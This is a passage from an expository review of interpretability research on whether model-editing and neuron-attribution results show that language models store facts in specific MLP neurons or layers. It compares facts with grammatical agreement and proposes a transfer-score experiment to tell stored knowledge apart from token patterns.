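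Inference-time intervention, an existing method, selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. It then adds a fixed vector to their outputs, based on the average difference between their activations for true and false answers. Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads greatly improved the model's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

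Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, changing the chosen heads worked about as well as training the attention outputs throughout the model, but changing random heads often worked just as well. The earlier gap between chosen and random heads seems to have arisen because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edit. Heads that didn't separate true from false answers therefore also gave a poor direction for the edit.

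Wang and Veitch then edited one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 matched the best results when edited alone, though none of the 5 had been good at separating true from false answers. Location still made some difference, since the other 19 did less well. But if the sample is typical, editing any one of roughly 200 heads in the model would work as well, so success at one of them is weak evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

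The single-head edits were also less local than they sound. In Wang and Veitch's formula, the added vector passes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The edit can therefore use information that isn't in the chosen head.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" of localisation. They point out that an edit does establish localisation in a trivial sense, because it shows that changing the edited location can change the behaviour. But it can't establish that the location is unique, or even that it is necessary.

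### From truthfulness to MLP neurons

One counterexample is enough to show that editing success doesn't guarantee localisation. But the experiment on attention heads can't show how often editing success is misleading evidence of localisation for facts and MLP neurons.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME can install specific false answers in nearly any layer. ROME therefore faces the same problem as Wang and Veitch's method, even though making a model name Rome as Canada's capital requires specific content, while truthfulness is a general tendency that many small changes might encourage. Both methods search for the vector that best produces the desired output. An edit with that much freedom can succeed in many places, so we can learn little about any one of them from its success.

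Suppression, at the other extreme, involves no optimisation, so its effect depends entirely on what the neuron was doing. When suppressing neuron 1094 lowers the probability of plural words, this is real evidence that BERT normally uses the neuron to promote them. But this evidence concerns the neuron's role in choosing words, and doesn't show whether the neuron stores the information or passes it on from elsewhere.

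Dai and colleagues' rewriting of neurons falls between these cases. It follows a fixed recipe, as inference-time intervention does, so a better edit might have narrowed the gap between the chosen neurons and the random ones. The random neurons also had a disadvantage unrelated to storage, because many are probably close to inactive on any given prompt, and rewriting the value of a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect. A fairer test would optimise the values of random neurons that are as active as the chosen ones. If editing these neurons installed new facts equally well, the success of the original edits would no longer be evidence that the chosen neurons store the facts.

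### How an edit can win without replacing the fact

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work in so many places because they suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was about 35 times its usual contribution to the original one, and attention in later layers relied heavily on this signal. The edited model gave the false answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given the true ones 0.045.

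They also trained a single mask to zero out some of the edited matrix's weights and restore the original answers after thousands of different edits. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights made the original answer more likely than the edited one again in 82% of edits not used to train the mask. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. So edits to very different facts seem to depend on many of the same weights.

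Holmov and colleagues take the return of the original answers as evidence that the edits never erased them. The edits didn't erase them, but that is partly a consequence of how ROME works. ROME adds a new term to the matrix and leaves the old weights in place, so disrupting the new term could restore the old answer even if the edited layer stored it. The unusually strong signal and its effect on attention are better evidence that the edits work by overpowering the rest of the model.

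*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example of the same difference. Before editing, a model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and words related to South Africa first appeared among its top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had just replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, but it fits Holmov and colleagues' account.

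These results don't rule out that MLP layers store facts. Holmov and colleagues allow that they may, and suggest that ROME takes advantage of the way attention retrieves those facts. Their results mainly count against treating a successful edit as a sign that the edited layer held the original fact.

### Does understanding a model help to edit it?

Hase and colleagues concluded from their results that knowing more about how a model works internally may not always show researchers how to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues "take exception" to this. They blame the narrow focus on MLP layers and expect that an account of the whole model, including attention, will make its behaviour easier to control.

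The two positions are closer than this suggests. Hase and colleagues say only that understanding may not always help, and they think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. Niu and colleagues make a prediction about methods that were still at an early stage, and their experiments do not test it. Earlier in their paper, Niu and colleagues also report Hase and colleagues as concluding that mechanistic understanding does reveal insights about the consequences of editing, which is inconsistent with their later description.

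Later work gives some support to the optimistic side. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that its neuron-level method edited facts more successfully, and with fewer unwanted changes, than earlier methods that relied on causal tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of understanding more directly by comparing parts of the model chosen for their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, with MLP layers that seem to retrieve facts. To find these layers for facts about athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

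They then trained the selected parts of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give false answers about which sports certain athletes play. The number of trainable parameters was the same for the lookup layers, the parts found by tracing and a random selection. The differences were clear on stricter tests:

- On multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used, models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer far more often than the others, with a lead of more than 40%.
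- When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, the models also recovered up to 63% of the other half if the edits had followed causal tracing, but only about 20% if the edits had changed the lookup layers.

So location can matter when the test measures more than whether the answer changed. An edit that survives a new format and resists relearning is less likely to have only covered up the old fact, so its success is better evidence of where the fact was stored. But when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most choices of location worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the edits to individual athletes.

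These results support Niu and colleagues' expectation that a better understanding of a model can improve editing, but fit less well with their advice to look beyond the MLP layers. Niu and colleagues wrote that "manipulating only the MLP weights is not enough", but Guo and colleagues' most robust edits changed only those weights.

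## How could stored knowledge be told apart from a token expression pattern?

Niu and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that what MLP layers store about agreement does not amount to knowledge. Testing this claim requires that stored knowledge and a token expression pattern produce different behaviour.

### What is a token expression pattern?

Niu and colleagues describe token expression patterns but don't define them. They say the patterns are complex and linguists can often interpret them, but the information in them does not fit "linguistically or factually defined categories". They add that ROME changes these patterns inconsistently when the same knowledge is expressed in different ways.

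Taken loosely, "token expression pattern" covers everything a language model does, including any use it makes of stored facts, because a model always outputs probabilities for tokens in a context. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar inference, that a model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's training objective doesn't determine how the system meets it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. A neuron that promotes *Ottawa* could likewise be part of how a model keeps track of Canada's capital.

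If a token expression pattern is tied to particular words and knowledge is tied to what the words mean, the distinction can be tested, because a pattern should depend on how the prompt is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but answers "Hamburg" when the prompt describes the city in a longer phrase.

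A pattern should also depend on word frequency, but so should knowledge, since a model learns a fact better when the fact appears more often in training. They should differ in whether training on one wording helps with another. Suppose the training text states Canada's capital 1,000 times in one wording and 10 times in another. If the model stores the fact, both wordings should benefit from all 1,010 sentences. If it stores a separate pattern for each wording, the second should be much weaker.

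Finally, a token expression pattern shouldn't transfer to equivalent statements worded differently. Editing the answer about a toothache should leave the answer about tooth pain unchanged, as it did in GPT-2 XL.

Edited facts and number neurons are quite different by these tests. The toothache edit reached too few expressions. BERT's plural neuron appeared for every plural noun, but it also affected *scattered*, so it reaches too many words. The term "token expression pattern" therefore covers both an edit that is too narrow and a neuron that is too broad.

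### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Niu and colleagues mention substitutability *salva veritate* as a reasonable standard of paraphrase, meaning that swapping equivalent expressions never turns a true sentence into a false one. Philosophers have long known that this standard fails for sentences about what people believe. In Gottlob Frege's example, someone can believe that the sun lights the morning star without believing that it lights the evening star, although both are Venus. Similarly, someone who has never met the word "odontalgia" can know that dentists treat toothache without knowing who treats odontalgia.

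People's knowledge also fails to transfer even when they have the relevant words. Many people who can recite the alphabet need a moment to say which letter comes before *q*, and some can recall a phone number only by starting from the first digit. A failure of transfer is therefore not enough to rule out knowledge, since by that standard people would know very little.

The contrast therefore seems to be one of degree, but the pattern of failures is still informative. When a person fails to apply a fact, there is usually a missing link, such as an unknown synonym or a step of reasoning they didn't take. The unedited GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and "odontalgia" alike, so a missing synonym is a poor explanation for the edit's failure to spread. However, only the edited answer failed in this way, and the knowledge-neuron thesis is about the original answer, which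 passed the same test.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | What it requires of a model, besides truth where relevant | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
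|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | high confidence in the statement and in everything it implies, with no belief that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | high confidence and a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | the statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
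| Intellectual virtue | the model believes the statement only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | as for true belief, but only probably, and only for relevant implications | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The knowledge-neuron thesis is closest to the third definition, which both groups rejected. On that definition, a model knows whatever is in a certain store, so finding the store would mean finding the knowledge. Fierro and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues had explored components for memorisation, but nobody, as far as they knew, had identified components for knowledge. Their point is close to Niu and colleagues' complaint, though it allows that MLP layers may store something.

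The edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada can't produce knowledge on the other four definitions, because Rome isn't the capital of Canada. Most editing experiments also install false answers, so they could produce a belief at most. Under the strict definition of belief used here, the model would have to accept everything that follows from the edit and reject everything that conflicts with it. The failures of symmetry alone show that it doesn't.

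But ordinary facts can fail this strict test too. Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed and also answered that platypuses have fur, but it then answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict definition the model doesn't know that they are. Most people would probably fail for the same reason, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal thing to say about mammals in general. The strict definition would also require anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem.

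Under the definition based on predictive success, Fierro and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals, because the belief about eggs is true of most mammals. This definition makes knowledge a matter of degree, which one can measure by the share of relevant implications the model gets right. A ROME edit would count as partial knowledge, since edits succeeded on about half of the portability prompts.

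The definitions based on justification and virtue depend on how a belief arose. An edited belief fits these definitions poorly, because an optimiser chose the new value to produce a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. The definitions have little to do with where the model stores the belief, so we can't use them to determine whether an MLP layer stores it.

Any of the five definitions is harder to apply to the number neurons, because they define knowledge of statements and "those horses" is not a statement. Choosing the right determiner is arguably better described as knowing how to do something, a kind of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues set aside. A defender of the knowledge-neuron thesis who counts grammar as knowledge would therefore need either a different definition of knowledge for grammar or a way to treat agreement as a set of beliefs about English.

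### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask a question closer to the thesis because it concerns internal representations. They look for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They count it as belief-like to the extent that it matches the truth (accuracy), treats logically related sentences consistently (coherence), works the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affects what the model does (use).

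Neither of BERT's number neurons marks sentences as true, so neither is a candidate for a belief in this sense. But one can use the same standards to ask how well the neurons represent singular and plural:

| Standard | Edited fact | Number neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | false by design | the search separates singular and plural determiners almost perfectly |
| Coherence | poor on reversal, mixed on negation | the two neurons have opposite effects on most words |
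| Uniformity | unmeasured | poor, since other neurons are involved with verbs and pronouns |
| Use | strong, since the model nearly always gives the new answer | moderate, since probabilities shift but few choices change |

Neither the number neurons nor the edited fact meets these standards well enough to be called belief-like without reservation, but they fall short in different places. The number neurons do well on accuracy and fairly well on coherence, which is the edited fact's weakest standard. If these standards separate knowledge from token expression patterns, the grammatical example is in some ways the better candidate for knowledge, whereas Niu and colleagues' argument depends on it being the worse one.

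Researchers could fill the gap under uniformity with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. They would train it to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then apply it to edited statements. If the probe classified "The capital of Canada is Rome" as true after the edit, then the edit would have changed more than the next word. But researchers would first need to check the probe on many subjects, because it might have learned to detect something other than truth.

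### Neurons tied to the question

Several accounts keep some form of storage but change what is stored or where. Chen and colleagues propose that a fact's neurons depend on the query, which they call "query localisation", and that attention helps to select those neurons.

They searched for neurons separately for each PARAREL wording of a fact in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Their consistency score is the share of the neurons found for a fact that appear for more than one wording. If three wordings yield the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only one of the four neurons, B, appears more than once, so the score is 0.25.

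With a fixed cut-off and Dai and colleagues' search method, 44% of facts in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA-2 and 84% in Llama-3 counted as inconsistent. Those facts had average consistency scores of 0.03 or 0.04. Even the "consistent" facts averaged just 0.16 to 0.21, so most of their neurons appeared for only one wording. Two other search methods gave similar results, but all three are based on integrated gradients and could share its errors. A noisy search would also give low scores, whatever the model stores.

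Chen and colleagues then ran a better test by editing the neurons. In Llama-3, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact removed the answer to that wording in 34% of cases, but to other wordings in only 4%. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the figure for other wordings from 4% to 40%, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

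They suppressed the positions with the highest attention scores. Activations fell in the neurons for the current wording but changed little in neurons for other wordings and in random neurons. They conclude that attention selects neurons and doesn't store the fact.

This account doesn't answer the grammar challenge. In BERT, agreement would probably count as more consistent than most facts, since the method kept finding the same plural neuron. In GPT-2, putting an adjective before the noun changed most of the neurons it found, so agreement might look more like an inconsistent fact. The method would find agreement "stored" in either case. The inconsistent facts arguably support Niu and colleagues, because they depend on wording.

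One result is evidence against query localisation, although Chen and colleagues present it as support. They scored each neuron by its average attribution across wordings, minus a penalty for how much the attribution varied. In Llama-3, erasing the highest-scoring neurons removed answers to other wordings of inconsistent facts in 30% of cases, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So even these facts seem to have some neurons that matter across wordings, as the original thesis predicted.

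### Circuits and sparse features

Yunzhi Yao and colleagues proposed knowledge circuits in 2024, extending the idea of knowledge neurons to networks that include attention as well as MLP layers. Their proposal follows Niu and colleagues' advice to look beyond MLP weights but keeps the word "knowledge".

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for both capitals and subject–verb agreement, so the existence of a circuit can't be used to tell facts from grammar. A circuit could be enough to produce a behaviour whether its parts hold knowledge or patterns of words. Circuits are more useful for comparing how a model handles facts and word patterns. For example, it would be relevant if the circuit for a country's capital were also used to answer other questions about that country, while the circuit for an arbitrary phrase were used only for that phrase.

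*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), by much the same team that proposed query localisation, argues that individual neurons are too mixed to be good units of storage. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons, probably far fewer than the facts it has learned, so many neurons must contribute to several unrelated facts. The paper instead uses features from sparse autoencoders for two Gemma-2 models as its units.

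To remove a feature, the researchers translated the activations into features, set one to zero, translated the result back and let the model continue. Removing the strongest features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of suppressing knowledge neurons. Translation errors could explain part of the difference, since suppressing a neuron directly requires no translation. The strongest features also came from the vector that the whole transformer layer passes on. That vector combines the MLP layer's output with information from attention and earlier layers, so the features' effect is little evidence that MLP weights store the fact.

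The team also taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's Social Security number, each in six wordings. They then tried to erase these facts by setting MLP weights to zero, choosing the weights with either features or neurons:

| Approximate result | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Erased the answer to the original question | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Erased the answer to other wordings | 0.70 | 0.25 |
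| Left answers to unrelated questions correct | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Erasure transferred to other wordings much better when it targeted features instead of neurons, so some of the apparent dependence on wording may come from using neurons as the unit. But a Social Security number is close to an arbitrary pairing, because almost nothing else about a person follows from it. If erasing one transfers across wordings, such transfer is too easy a test of knowledge. Erasure can also transfer more easily than a newly installed answer, since broad damage can remove an answer in every wording. About three in ten unrelated answers were wrong after the feature-based erasure.

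If features were the units, grammatical agreement would also look as "stored" as facts do. Solinsky and Pakhomov had similar success with grammar when they removed or added features for the plural. Better units may make the storage claim more precise, but they don't explain why editing a fact should count as evidence of knowledge when editing a verb doesn't.

### More precise edits to neurons

The editing method in *Precise Localization of Memories*, called FiNE, goes back to individual neurons but chooses them in a different way. For each neuron *i* and answer token *t*, it calculates

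$$c_{i,t} = q_i\,(W_u v_i)_t$$

Here $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $W_u$ is the matrix that converts the model's internal vectors into token scores. The result estimates how much the neuron directly promotes the answer token. FiNE selects the neurons with the highest estimates, about 20 per fact in GPT-J, and trains a change to their value vectors until the model gives the new answer.

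The table shows the results, in per cent, for LLaMA-2 7B on a set of false facts. In the last column, the researchers used random neurons instead of the chosen ones.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | FiNE | FiNE, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 27.0 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Gives it under another name for the subject | 27.8 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Combines it with other facts | 26.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 34.6 |
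| Gets logically related facts right | 26.1 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| Leaves the subject's other properties alone | | 49.1 | 92.6 | 89.4 |

FiNE avoids much of the damage that ROME does to other facts about the same subject. Its edits also transfer better to other names for the subject. But on logically related facts it scores only 2.7 points above the unedited model, which is within the margin of error. So a precise edit can carry over to an equivalent name and still have almost no effect on facts that are logically related to it.

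The most useful comparison is with the random neurons. Editing them produced the new answer almost as often as editing the chosen neurons, so success on the edited prompt is again weak evidence about location. On aliases, however, the chosen neurons did 15.9 points better, and the gap was 29.8 points in GPT-J and 10.6 in Llama-3. Transfer to aliases therefore depends on location much more than success on the edited prompt does.

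FiNE would very probably find neurons for agreement too, because its formula selects neurons that promote a token, and *those* is a token just as *India* is. Its examples also show how hard it can be to separate words from meanings. For a fact about Indian citizenship, the tokens that one of the chosen LLaMA-2 neurons promotes most strongly are *Indian*, *Indians*, *India*, *Indiana* and *Ind*. The first three suggest the country, but *Indiana* and *Ind* suggest spelling. Another neuron chosen for the same fact promotes *Raj* and *Beng* along with *India*, which looks much more like a topic.

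### An experiment that could decide

The studies of query localisation, sparse features and FiNE tested facts but not grammatical agreement. A more decisive experiment would apply one method to facts, agreement and arbitrary word pairings in the same model. The pairings would provide the missing baseline, because no other facts can be inferred from them and nobody would call them knowledge of the world.

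To control how often the model has seen each item, researchers could teach it new ones:

| Type | What the model learns | Edit | Test of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The capital of Zubland is Mirto | Mirto to Pelk | Zubland's government sits in ___ |
| Agreement | The dax *are* asleep | *are* to *is* | The dax *have* or *has* eaten |
| Arbitrary pairing | "copper lantern" comes before "Tuesday" | Tuesday to Friday | "lamp made of copper" comes before ___ |

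The model would see each type equally often, but some of its wordings much more often than others. This would also test the prediction about frequency. If the model stores each wording separately, an edit made through the most common wording should have less effect on the other wordings.

Researchers would choose the neurons using some of the wordings and keep others for testing. For each edit, they would measure the change in the log odds of the new answer against the old one. Call this change $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ on the edited prompt, $\Delta_{\text{equiv}}$ on equivalent or implied statements, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ on comparable statements that should stay the same. A simple transfer score is then

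$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{equiv}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{edit}}}$$

If the three changes are 10, 6 and 1, the score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ prevents an edit from scoring well just by promoting the new word everywhere. Repeating every edit on random neurons that are equally active would show how much of the transfer depends on which neurons are edited.

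The arbitrary pairings should score close to zero. If they don't, some transfer happens merely because the model represents phrases with similar meanings in similar ways, and the scores for facts and agreement count as evidence only if they are higher than the score for the arbitrary pairings.

| Facts compared with pairings | Agreement compared with pairings | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| about the same | about the same | the edits change word patterns in both cases |
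| much higher | about the same | editing reaches something in facts that it doesn't reach in grammar, which would answer the grammar challenge |
| much higher | much higher | both go beyond word patterns, so Niu and colleagues' contrast with knowledge fails for both |
| about the same | much higher | grammar is the better case of stored knowledge, and the thesis fails for the facts it was meant to explain |

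The experiment would need several editing methods, because a low score for one could result from a flaw in that method. It would also have to leave out any equivalent statement that the unedited model gets wrong, since an edit can't be expected to carry over to a statement that the model never connected to the original. Reversed statements need a separate score because of the reversal curse.

Items learned in a brief round of extra training may be stored differently from those learned from billions of sentences. A second version could therefore use capital cities and verbs that the model already knows. Fixed phrases such as "kith and kin" could replace the arbitrary pairings, since a model can learn the last word without learning what "kith" means.
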